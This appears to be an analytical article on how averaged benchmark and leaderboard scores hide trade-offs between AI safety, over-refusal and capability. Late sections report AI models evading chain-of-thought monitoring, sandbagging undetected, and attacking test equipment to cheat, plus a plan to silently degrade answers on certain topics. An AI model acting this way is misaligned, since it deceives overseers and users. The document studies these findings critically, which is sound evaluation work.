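Small revisions can also change the top rankings. Version 4.3 kept the category weights of version 4.2 but replaced tests that carried 15% of the total weight. Astra moved from second place to a tie for first, and its lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew from 4 points to 6. On the new version of Terminal-Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line, Astra leads Sol by 19.2 percentage points. At a weight of 10%, that lead accounts for 1.9 of the 6 points.

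Artificial Analysis gave sensible reasons for these changes. It wanted harder and more realistic tasks. It also wanted to make it harder for developers to train on the tests, so it doubled the share of weight on tests with private questions or answers to 40%, then raised it to 45%. It had been planning the next full version for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches.

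Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 on 4 September, a day after OpenAI began to release Astra, according to AFP. It said the field was moving too fast to wait. Nothing in the announcement suggests an attempt to favour Astra, and a competitor's model came first. But outsiders can't tell whether a revision corrects a poor test or an unwelcome result, because both kinds of revision happen after the results are in. In its June announcement, the company said it aimed to choose tests for version 4.1 that separate the leading models better, which also requires some knowledge of how those models score.

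### How a decline can disappear

Suppose A's developer replaces it with A2, which scores 0.94 on capability and 0.44 on safety, while the leaderboard raises the weight on capability from 0.50 to 0.55.

| Model | Old edition | New edition |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.90, 0.50) | 0.700 | 0.720 |
| A2 (0.94, 0.44) | 0.690 | 0.715 |

A2 is worse than A in both editions. But if the leaderboard tested A only in the old edition and A2 only in the new one, readers would see the score rise from 0.700 to 0.715. The full table shows that the new weights raised the score by 0.020 and switching to A2 lowered it by 0.005.

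Changing the weights between editions can hide dominance. Within one edition, positive weights never rank a model above one that dominates it, but comparing scores across editions can. A successor with scores of 0.89 and 0.49 would be worse than A on both objectives, yet its weighted sum of 0.710 in the new edition would exceed A's 0.700 in the old one.

Never changing an index also has drawbacks, because it ends up scoring models on tests that every leading model passes or that developers have learned to train on. New tests may be much better than the old ones, but switching to them makes it harder for readers to compare scores over time. Evaluators can preserve most of that comparability.

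### Rules for changing the rules

The most direct way to keep a model launch or a developer's complaint from prompting a change of weights is to publish the rule for revisions before the results that might trigger one. For example, an evaluator could announce that its leaderboard will drop a capability test once the top five models' scores are within the test's margin of error, and that new editions will appear on two fixed dates a year. If the field changes too quickly for this schedule, the evaluator can publish the new edition as a trial beside the official one until the next date. The people who choose the new weights could also work without seeing how each candidate weighting ranks the current models.

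Rescoring old models is just as important, and Artificial Analysis does some of this. Its version 4.3 results include Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as well as newer models. A complete comparison also requires scoring new models on the old edition, for at least one overlapping round, so that readers can separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the model. These extra runs cost money, and an old model can't be rerun once its developer withdraws it. If the evaluator has stored the models' answers and only the graders or the weights change, it can recalculate the old scores without running the models again.

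The evaluator should label each score with its version number and publish the component scores with it. Anyone can then apply the old weights to the new results, provided the tests are the same. If some tests change, the evaluator can keep a few others fixed in every edition as a common reference and show their scores separately, even if their weight in the total is zero. In the example of A and A2, a safety column would show the fall from 0.50 to 0.44 under any weights.

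## How does an average hide a conflict between safety and capability?

A separate safety column would reveal a decline like A2's, unless the safety score itself combines results that move in opposite directions. Suppose an evaluator takes half the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and adds half the share of harmless requests that it answers. Three very different programs then get the same score:

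| Program | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A plot with one axis for each rate separates all three, with the first two in opposite corners and the third halfway between them.

If R_h is the refusal rate on harmful requests and R_b the refusal rate on harmless ones, the score is

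(R_h + 1 − R_b)/2 = 0.5 + (R_h − R_b)/2

The score depends only on the gap between the two refusal rates. If a developer makes a model more cautious and both rates rise by 20 percentage points, the score stays the same. *CyberDualEval* calls this gap "refusal quality." It measures how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart, but models with the same gap can suit very different users.

*SLIM* (2026), which presents a method for merging trained models, uses the half-and-half formula as a check because its main safety tests contain only harmful prompts. Gemma models merged this way refused 58.6% of harmful prompts and 5.6% of harmless ones, for a score of 76.5 out of 100. A model that refused 78.6% of harmful prompts and 25.6% of harmless ones would get the same score. Mukherjee and Tanjim's safety score for MoMHa has a similar structure, so the score could stay the same even if a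 harness made a model refuse more of both kinds of prompts.

A single refusal rate over a mixture of prompts is even harder to interpret, because it also depends on the mixture. Al Hasan and Biswas point out that if one demographic group appears more often among a benchmark's harmful prompts, models will seem to refuse requests about that group more often, even if they treat every group alike.

### Eight benchmarks and one safety score

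Whether a single safety score makes sense depends partly on whether different safety tests agree. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined this with 192 language models and eight benchmarks. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a person's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. The version they used gives the probability that a model passes a test item as

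P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability near that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time, and one a unit below passes 12%. "Ability" means only a tendency to give the response that scores well on the benchmark. On HarmBench, that usually means refusing a harmful request, and on OR-Bench-Hard, it means answering a harmless request that looks harmful.

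The team first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for the correlations between the eight sets of abilities. This step used the 134 models with complete scores. If the benchmarks all measured one general kind of safety, a single factor would explain most of the variance. One factor explained 47% and fitted the data poorly, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%:

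| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard scores are between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard.

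If two scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of r, the standard deviation of their average is √((1 + r)/2) times that of either score. This factor is 0.41 for a correlation of −0.67 and 0.34 for a correlation of −0.77. Averaging standardised abilities on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench with those on OR-Bench-Hard would therefore remove about 60% to 65% of the spread between models, making them look much more alike than they are.

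A plain average of all eight benchmarks has the opposite bias, because several of them reward refusal. If a developer makes a model stricter and it gains 10 points on each of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, the average would rise even if the model's score on OR-Bench-Hard fell by almost 30 points. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report distinct abilities separately, justify the weights in any combined score and check whether a new benchmark measures anything new.

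Their evidence against a single factor is stronger than their evidence for exactly three. They acknowledge that they can't clearly decide between two and three, and that the factors' names only summarize which benchmarks go together. "Truthfulness" is a strange label for Do-Not-Answer, which consists of requests that a model should refuse.

### How widespread is the conflict over refusals?

Other studies disagree about how closely caution and over-refusal are correlated. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family, for instance, scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of harmless borderline questions. An equally weighted average of the two would be about 90%, which suggests the models do well on both.

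Al Hasan and Biswas, by contrast, found almost no correlation across 21 models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a robot that attends to patients and also found almost none, with a rank correlation of −0.099 between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. Within the Claude and Gemini families, however, the correlations were −0.893 and −0.821, so models in those families that carried out fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones.

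As in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, models that do badly on both measures can hide a trade-off in the overall correlation. The two family results are suggestive at best, because each is based on only seven models. The choice of harmless prompts probably matters too. In the robot study, 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions, so there was little over-refusal to correlate with other measures. OR-Bench-Hard, by contrast, consists of prompts that are especially difficult for models.

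### Opposite changes in different models

Averaging over models can hide as much as averaging over tests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with any opinion the user expresses). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organise several calls to a model. In one scaffold, map-reduce, the model splits a task into smaller questions, answers each separately and combines the answers. The main study has 60,112 scored responses.

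The table gives the share of answers that were not sycophantic. It leaves out the sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, because the provider served a different version for these questions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
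| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

With map-reduce, Opus became much more sycophantic and Llama much less, and their changes differ by 35.6 points. The average in the bottom row hides this by suggesting that map-reduce makes no difference to sycophancy, so it isn't useful to a company planning to use Opus with this scaffold.

Gringras's refusal test also shows how hidden weights affect the way gains and losses cancel in an average. It has 375 harmless prompts and 125 harmful ones, so a model that answered every prompt would score 75%. The models averaged 74.5% when answering directly and 8.4 points more with map-reduce. GPT-5.2's over-refusal rate fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. Since there are three times as many harmless prompts, a 10-point drop in over-refusal makes up for a 30-point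 drop in refusals of harmful requests.

Gringras then estimated how reliable a composite of the four safety tests would be, using a coefficient called G:

G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

The variance between models reflects lasting differences in their overall safety. The error variance reflects how much their averages would shift with a different selection of tests and scaffolds. A G near 1 means that another selection would give much the same ranking, and a G near 0 means that the ranking depends mostly on the selection. The estimate of G was 0.251. On Gringras's figures, the standard deviation is about 2.6 percentage points for the lasting differences between models and about 4.5 for the error.

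But the 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, which includes both a useless composite and a very good one. The interval is wide mainly because only five models had complete data, too few to estimate well how much models differ in general. Leaving out the sycophancy test raised the estimate to 0.58, and a method that could include the sixth model gave 0.37, but both intervals still start at 0. The composite's reliability is therefore very uncertain, and the result does not show that it is zero. G also depends on which models are in the sample. Adding some much less safe models would increase the variance between models and could raise G without any change to the tests.

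Gringras proposes a scorecard with a separate safety rate for each combination of test and scaffold, and no composite index. The scaffold's average effect explains only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while differences in that effect between tests explain 1.5%, so a composite would keep the smaller part and discard the larger. Gringras concludes that a single score can't currently justify a decision about whether to deploy a model. This is a reasonable burden of proof, since anyone who relies on a composite should be able to show that it is reliable. It doesn't rule out a composite based on more tests. Gringras projects that 12 tests and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51.

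### Opposite changes on different questions

A score for one model on one test is still an average over questions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared three successive OpenAI models on 900 questions testing knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. They asked each model every question 50 times to separate real changes from luck. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test that allowed for the number of questions.

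| Upgrade | Test | Change in average | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
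| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Reliable gains and losses occur together in all nine comparisons. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the two models' answers to each question 1,000 times, the same procedure found no reliable changes in at least 95% of the shuffles.

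The shares would probably be smaller on many popular benchmarks, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. The results also depend on how strictly answers are scored. GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.9 points worse than GPT-5.5 at following instructions under strict scoring, but the loss almost vanished when the scorer tolerated small differences in format. None of the tests measured safety, but an average safety score can hide losses in the same way. For example, an update might block more requests for malware but begin to answer some about poisons.

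In *SURE*, Han, Jung and Lee describe a release procedure they designed to catch safety failures that an update brings back. A reviewer runs the old and new versions on the same fixed set of safety prompts, judges the answers by a method declared in advance, and applies an exact paired test. The outcome is to release the update, block it or escalate the decision. The procedure also produces an audit card with the paired counts and the assumptions about the judge.

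The counts matter because new failures and new passes can also cancel out in a paired test. McNemar's test, the usual choice for yes-or-no results, considers only the prompts on which the two versions differ. If an update newly fails 15 prompts and newly passes 5, equally safe versions would produce a split at least that bad about 2% of the time. If it newly fails 15 and newly passes 15, the test finds no evidence of a change, but a reviewer who sees both counts can still examine the 15 new failures.

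Han and colleagues tried the procedure on 10 pairs of models with 12 judges, and the test rejected the update in 56 of the 120 cases. Depending on the pair, the labels of 0 to 11 judges led to a rejection. Since no pair had more than 11 rejections, the 56 must be spread over at least six pairs, and in each of those the decision depended on the judge. Changing the statistical test made far less difference, as alternative tests agreed in 95 of 96 comparisons.

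### When safety training lowers ability

Safety training can make a model over-refuse, declining requests it could help with, and can also make it worse at tasks it still attempts. *Safety Tax* (2025) followed models through reasoning training and then safety training. The first stage improved their reasoning but made them less safe, and the second restored their safety but weakened their reasoning. After safety training on a dataset called DirectRefusal, the reasoning accuracy of DeepSeek32B and LIMO fell by 15.16 and 14.64 points.

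*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the loss formally. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards, then

safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ), or zero if performance has not fallen.

By this definition, a developer has to measure the tax, and it may turn out to be zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead builds the loss into its definition, saying that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". Its evidence is that earlier attempts to reduce the tax still left a slight loss. This shows that those methods fell short, but not that a loss is inevitable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several newer attempts, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for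 reasoning. It also cites evidence that training on reasoning data can severely damage safety, so training for either safety or capability can harm the other.

An average can hide this kind of loss completely. If safety training lowers a model's reasoning score from 0.60 to 0.45 and raises its safety score from 0.60 to 0.75, the equally weighted average remains 0.60. Reporting the scores separately shows the loss but not its cause. A model might score lower on mathematics because it makes more mistakes or because it now refuses some of the questions, and the two problems need different remedies. Xu and Wu's scoring method helps distinguish these causes because it records refusals, wrong answers and badly formatted answers separately.

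### When safety scores follow capability

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared common safety benchmarks with measures of general capability and training compute across dozens of chat models, and found that many of the benchmarks correlate highly with capability. A developer can therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

Averaging a capability score with a safety score that correlates with it counts capability twice. If the two scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.8, their average has a correlation of √((1 + 0.8)/2), or about 0.95, with capability alone. The ranking is almost a capability ranking, even though safety nominally has half the weight. The average also makes it hard to notice a model that is less safe than others of similar capability. To find such models, an evaluator can predict each model's safety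 score from its capability score and report the difference between the actual and predicted safety scores.

A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, since a more capable model may be better at recognising a harmful request. *Safetywashing* also warns that a low correlation doesn't guarantee quality; random numbers would have a correlation of about zero.

More recent work shows that the relationship varies between tests. The safety measure in *PropensityBench* is almost unrelated to users' ratings of the models, but in other tests a model can appear safer by being less capable. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) includes WMDP (Bio), a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A model counts as safe on a question when it gets the answer wrong. If an evaluator averaged this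 score with the score from a biology capability test, an increase in knowledge would raise the capability score and lower the safety score.

In another example, a hundred of HarmBench's items ask a model to reproduce copyrighted text. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's result on these items depends mostly on what it memorised during training, and much less on whether it recognises a harmful request. A model that has never seen a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, even if it doesn't refuse.

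### What averages do well

Averages reduce noise. If four tests measure the same tendency and each has an independent error of 2 points, their average has an error of 1 point. When the scores agree, as most did in StoreBench, an average also loses little information about how the models compare.

Spagliardi and colleagues provide some support for averaging within a benchmark. They fitted an item response model with a single ability to each of six safety benchmarks. The resulting scores ranked the AI models in almost the same order as plain averages did, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. This is weaker evidence that each benchmark measures only one thing, because the fitted model allowed for only one ability.

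Averages were less informative near the top of the scale. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95. The remaining differences can still be important. With 1,000 prompts, a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses, while 0.999 means one.

Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single ability was enough to account for HarmBench results, using data on 81 AI models from the HELM Safety leaderboard. They hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. The best statistical model with a single ability had a prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with separate abilities for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and copyright. After the team removed the copyright items, separating the other two groups still improved predictions, but by less.

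These results are compatible with those of Spagliardi and colleagues. An average can rank models in nearly the same order as the best single-ability score and still hide the fact that two models with equal averages fail on different kinds of request.

### When each axis is an average

A plot of safety against capability, or of safety against over-refusal, can also hide conflicts if one of its axes is an average. *STAR-S* (2026) plots safety against over-refusal for several training methods, but its over-refusal axis is an average over benchmarks. Such an average can hide differences between topics and between benchmarks. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused an average of 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. A model could therefore have a low average over-refusal rate and still be of little use to someone who studies discrimination.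 The benchmark's over-refusal scores also had a weak negative correlation with those from XSTest, a widely used test of the same problem.

The safety axis may combine even more datasets. In Libra-Leaderboard, it is an average over 57. HELM Safety uses four datasets to test refusals of harmful requests. Models pass between 92% and 94% of the items on average on three of them, so the fourth, HarmBench, accounts for most of the differences between models. If the four were weighted equally, a new model's 10-point gain on HarmBench would cancel out a 10-point drop on one of the others.

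Plotting every part separately means relying on noisier scores, because each part has fewer questions. HarmBench has 25 items on harassment, so a model's pass rate on them can have a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 for the full set. Splitting a score is most useful when its parts rank models differently or move in opposite directions, but evaluators may need to write more questions to make the separate scores precise enough to use.

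## How do developers and leaderboards weigh safety against capability?

Averaging safety and capability scores together can hide a conflict between them. An evaluator can avoid this by leaving safety out of the average, as the two best-known capability indices mostly do. Developers report safety separately, in documents called system cards, and their rules for releasing a model work more like thresholds than sums.

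### What the capability indices combine

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted sum. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1:

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
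| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

None of the index's components tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Two small components come closest to measuring safety. A third of the weight on AA-Omniscience, or 5% of the index, goes to not hallucinating, which means admitting ignorance instead of inventing an answer. AutomationBench-AA, in which a model operates simulated business software, includes guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start of a task and that the model must not break. A model that breaks one gets zero for the task, however much of the work it completed.

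The guardrail is a threshold within each task, but the index then averages the tasks, so good results elsewhere can still offset a violation. A model that completed every objective but broke a guardrail in one task out of five would score 0.80 on the test and lose 1 point out of 100 on the index. A gain of 10 percentage points on Terminal-Bench would offset that loss.

Capability gains can also easily offset a higher hallucination rate in the index. AA-Briefcase rates models by comparing them with each other, and Artificial Analysis converts each rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 100 rating points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index, which offsets a rise of 15 percentage points in the hallucination rate. An earlier version gave hallucination slightly more weight, 6.25%. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence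 Index* reported rates of 88% and 85% for Google's models, against 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. In that version, this gap of 27 to 30 percentage points made a difference of less than 2 index points. But the leaders' scores were so close that even a small component could change their order. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives 51 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

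The Epoch Capabilities Index also gives each model one number, but it uses the item response formula from the last section instead of a weighted sum, treating each benchmark as a single item. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a statistical program estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope (the last section's "discrimination") from the published scores, so nobody sets weights by hand. The slopes still act partly as weights, though. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, are equally difficult on Epoch's scale but have slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

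Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, none of which appears to test safety. Adding safety tests wouldn't necessarily help, because the formula allows only positive slopes and so assumes that more capable models do better on every benchmark. If more capable models did worse on a safety test, the program would probably give that test a slope near zero and treat most of the differences in scores as noise.

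The list does include Cybench and ExploitBench, which test computer-security skills, so a model that gets better at exploiting software flaws rises in the index. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI has also classed the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws as a critical risk. A capability index can reasonably count such skills, but a higher score can also reflect greater risk.

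Some leaderboards report cost beside capability instead of combining the two into one score. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, publishes the cost per task with each score, so readers can plot the Pareto front and decide how much another correct answer is worth. Artificial Analysis (2026) also lists the average cost, time and output length per task next to its index. Neither practice requires an exchange rate between these measures and capability. An index could report safety the same way, with one column for harmful compliance and another for over-refusal.

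### When refusals lower a capability score

Safety can still affect a capability index through refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent evaluations of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and AI model engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testers who used the API got a refusal instead, and could either count it as a failure or retry the prompt on the older model.

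Vals AI, a testing company, published results both with retries and with refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the model's overall index score, which went from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers on roughly 8% of tasks, so the first-place score of 64.9 it reported was for a combination of two models.

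Both choices are legitimate, since some people use Fable 5 with the fallback and get the combined service, while others use it without the fallback and get the refusals. Neither score measures what the model could do without its safeguards. To address this, Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, also reported results for only the tasks Fable 5 had completed without the fallback. This removes the older model's influence but leaves a different and possibly easier set of tasks.

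A capability index that counts refusals as failures penalises over-refusal, since its questions are ordinary exam questions. But it gives no credit for refusing harmful requests. A developer who loosened a model's safety classifiers could therefore gain points, and could not lose any even if the model complied with more harmful requests.

The tester also has to know that a safeguard is active. Anthropic had planned for Fable 5 to limit its effectiveness, without notifying the user, on requests about developing frontier language models. The programmer Simon Willison recorded the outcry that followed and the company's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic then made these interventions visible. If they had stayed hidden, a tester could have mistaken a deliberate restriction for a lack of skill.

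### Can readers draw a front from a system card?

System cards usually report refusals of harmful requests separately from refusals of legitimate ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a "Safety Pareto chart" that plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improves on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures. If so, Astra dominates both models on these measures, and no weights are needed to rank it above them.

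Readers can also draw small Pareto fronts from the card's figures. The table below pairs two of its tests. HealthBench Professional grades answers to clinicians' questions. The other test measures the share of simulated office tasks in which the model did something unintended, such as making an unauthorised purchase or disclosing data. The models were told when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Model | HealthBench Professional | Unintended outcomes |
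|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 3.0% |

Astra dominates the other three. Without it, Sol and Terra would both be on the Pareto front, because Sol scores higher on health and Terra causes fewer unintended outcomes.

The health scores are themselves a weighted combination of quality and length. Long answers have more chances to satisfy the graders' criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI publishes the penalty rate and the unadjusted scores, so a reader who disagrees with the penalty can undo it.

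Astra's dominance depends on which objectives the chart includes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the card, also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra has more control over this text than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls fewer attempts at misbehaviour together with better concealment "exactly the scary combination". If monitorability were a third axis, Astra would no longer dominate Sol, and both would be on the front.

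Lower monitorability could also make one of the other scores look better than it should. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The graders judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, so if Astra writes down less that would incriminate it, some of the improvement may reflect only what the graders could see. Other results are less affected because they count actions. In one test, the models faced nearly impossible hacking problems and could cheat by attacking the testing equipment. Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this test covers only two planted targets.

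Anthropic's system cards likewise report results for harmful and harmless requests separately. The 2025 *Claude 4.1 System Card* already had one section for requests that the model should refuse, to which Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly 98.76% of the time, and another for benign requests. Separate results matter most when a model improves on one kind of request and gets worse on the other. On computer-security requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the company found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more, so neither model dominates the other on these requests. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

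The tradeoff between harmful answers and unnecessary refusals can be difficult even when both are rare. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, another LessWrong commentary, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78% of harmful requests but refused 0.23% of benign ones, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Suppose a stricter setting prevents one more harmful answer per 100 harmful requests and causes one more refusal per 1,000 benign requests. An equally weighted average of the two rates would improve. But if users send 100 benign requests on sensitive topics for every harmful one, the stricter setting causes ten unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer it prevents. That may be acceptable for questions about chemical weapons but not for questions about mild insults.

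Pareto fronts that include several developers are harder to draw. OpenAI builds its main safety tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because the policies, graders and data change. Anthropic uses different tests, so a reader can compare Astra with Sol, or Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6, but can't plot Astra and Sonnet 5 on the same chart of refusals.

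### An independent comparison

Outside testers can run the same safety tests on every company's models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) gives results for seven models, five of which answer questions in text. In the table below, the adversarial column covers jailbreaks, the multilingual column covers 18 languages, and the compliance column measures behaviour against official rules such as the EU AI Act. The last column is an equally weighted average, which isn't in the report.

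| Model | Standard tests | Adversarial | Multilingual | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59 | 54.26 | 77.50 | 90.22 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06 | 41.17 | 67.00 | 73.54 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19 | 33.42 | 64.00 | 77.11 | 63.7 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09 | 31.43 | 51.75 | 64.58 | 57.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60 | 46.39 | 45.97 | 45.97 | 51.2 |

Ma and colleagues rank the models separately on each measure and draw a profile of each, because they regard safety as too varied for a single number. GPT-5.2 leads on all four measures, so it dominates the others and would rank first under any positive weights. The profiles are more useful for comparing the remaining models. Without GPT-5.2, the Pareto front would contain Gemini, Qwen3-VL and Grok, but not Doubao, which Gemini dominates.

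Grok is on that reduced front because it has the second-best adversarial score. The report's summary omits this and places Grok last or near-last on every dimension. Someone who read only the average, or only the summary, would not know that Grok resisted text jailbreaks better than Gemini did. Grok's multilingual and compliance scores are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

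The profiles contain averages too. The first column combines five benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 doesn't lead on all of them. Gemini had the top score on a test of social bias, where scores ranged from 45% to 99%. Doubao beat GPT-5.2 by 95% to 92% on ALERT, a collection of prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Splitting the column would put Gemini and Doubao on the Pareto front beside GPT-5.2, though Doubao's place there would depend on three prompts out of a sample of 100.

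Results also changed with the type of input. Qwen3-VL came fourth of five against text attacks but second against attacks that included images, with 78.89%. GPT-5.2 scored 97.24% against the image attacks and 54.26% against the text ones. The text and image tests used different attacks, so this gap doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 handles images more safely than text. Still, the text result is more relevant to a buyer of a text-only service.

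The comparison is of limited use for weighing safety against usefulness. It includes no capability scores, and on four of the five standard benchmarks a classifier labels each response safe or unsafe, so a model that refused everything would score very well. The classifier, Qwen3Guard, comes from the same family as Qwen3-VL, one of the models tested. The team also used a Qwen model to remove easy prompts from three of the benchmarks, which could make them harder for Qwen3-VL than for the other models.

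### Release rules

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to act on all these results at once. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company assigns a model a level of dangerous capability in areas such as cybersecurity, and each level brings requirements for safeguards. In symbols, the rule amounts to this:

release only if gₖ ≥ r(cₖ) for every risk area k,

where cₖ is the model's level of dangerous capability in that area, gₖ is the strength of its safeguards, and r gives the minimum strength for each level.

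Here the safety requirement rises with dangerous capability, whereas a fixed threshold stays the same and a weighted sum lets more capability make up for weaker safety. Suppose safeguards must score 0.6 at one capability level and 0.9 at the next. A model with safeguards at 0.7 passes at the lower level. If its hacking skills improve enough to reach the higher level, it fails, even though its weighted sum has gone up.

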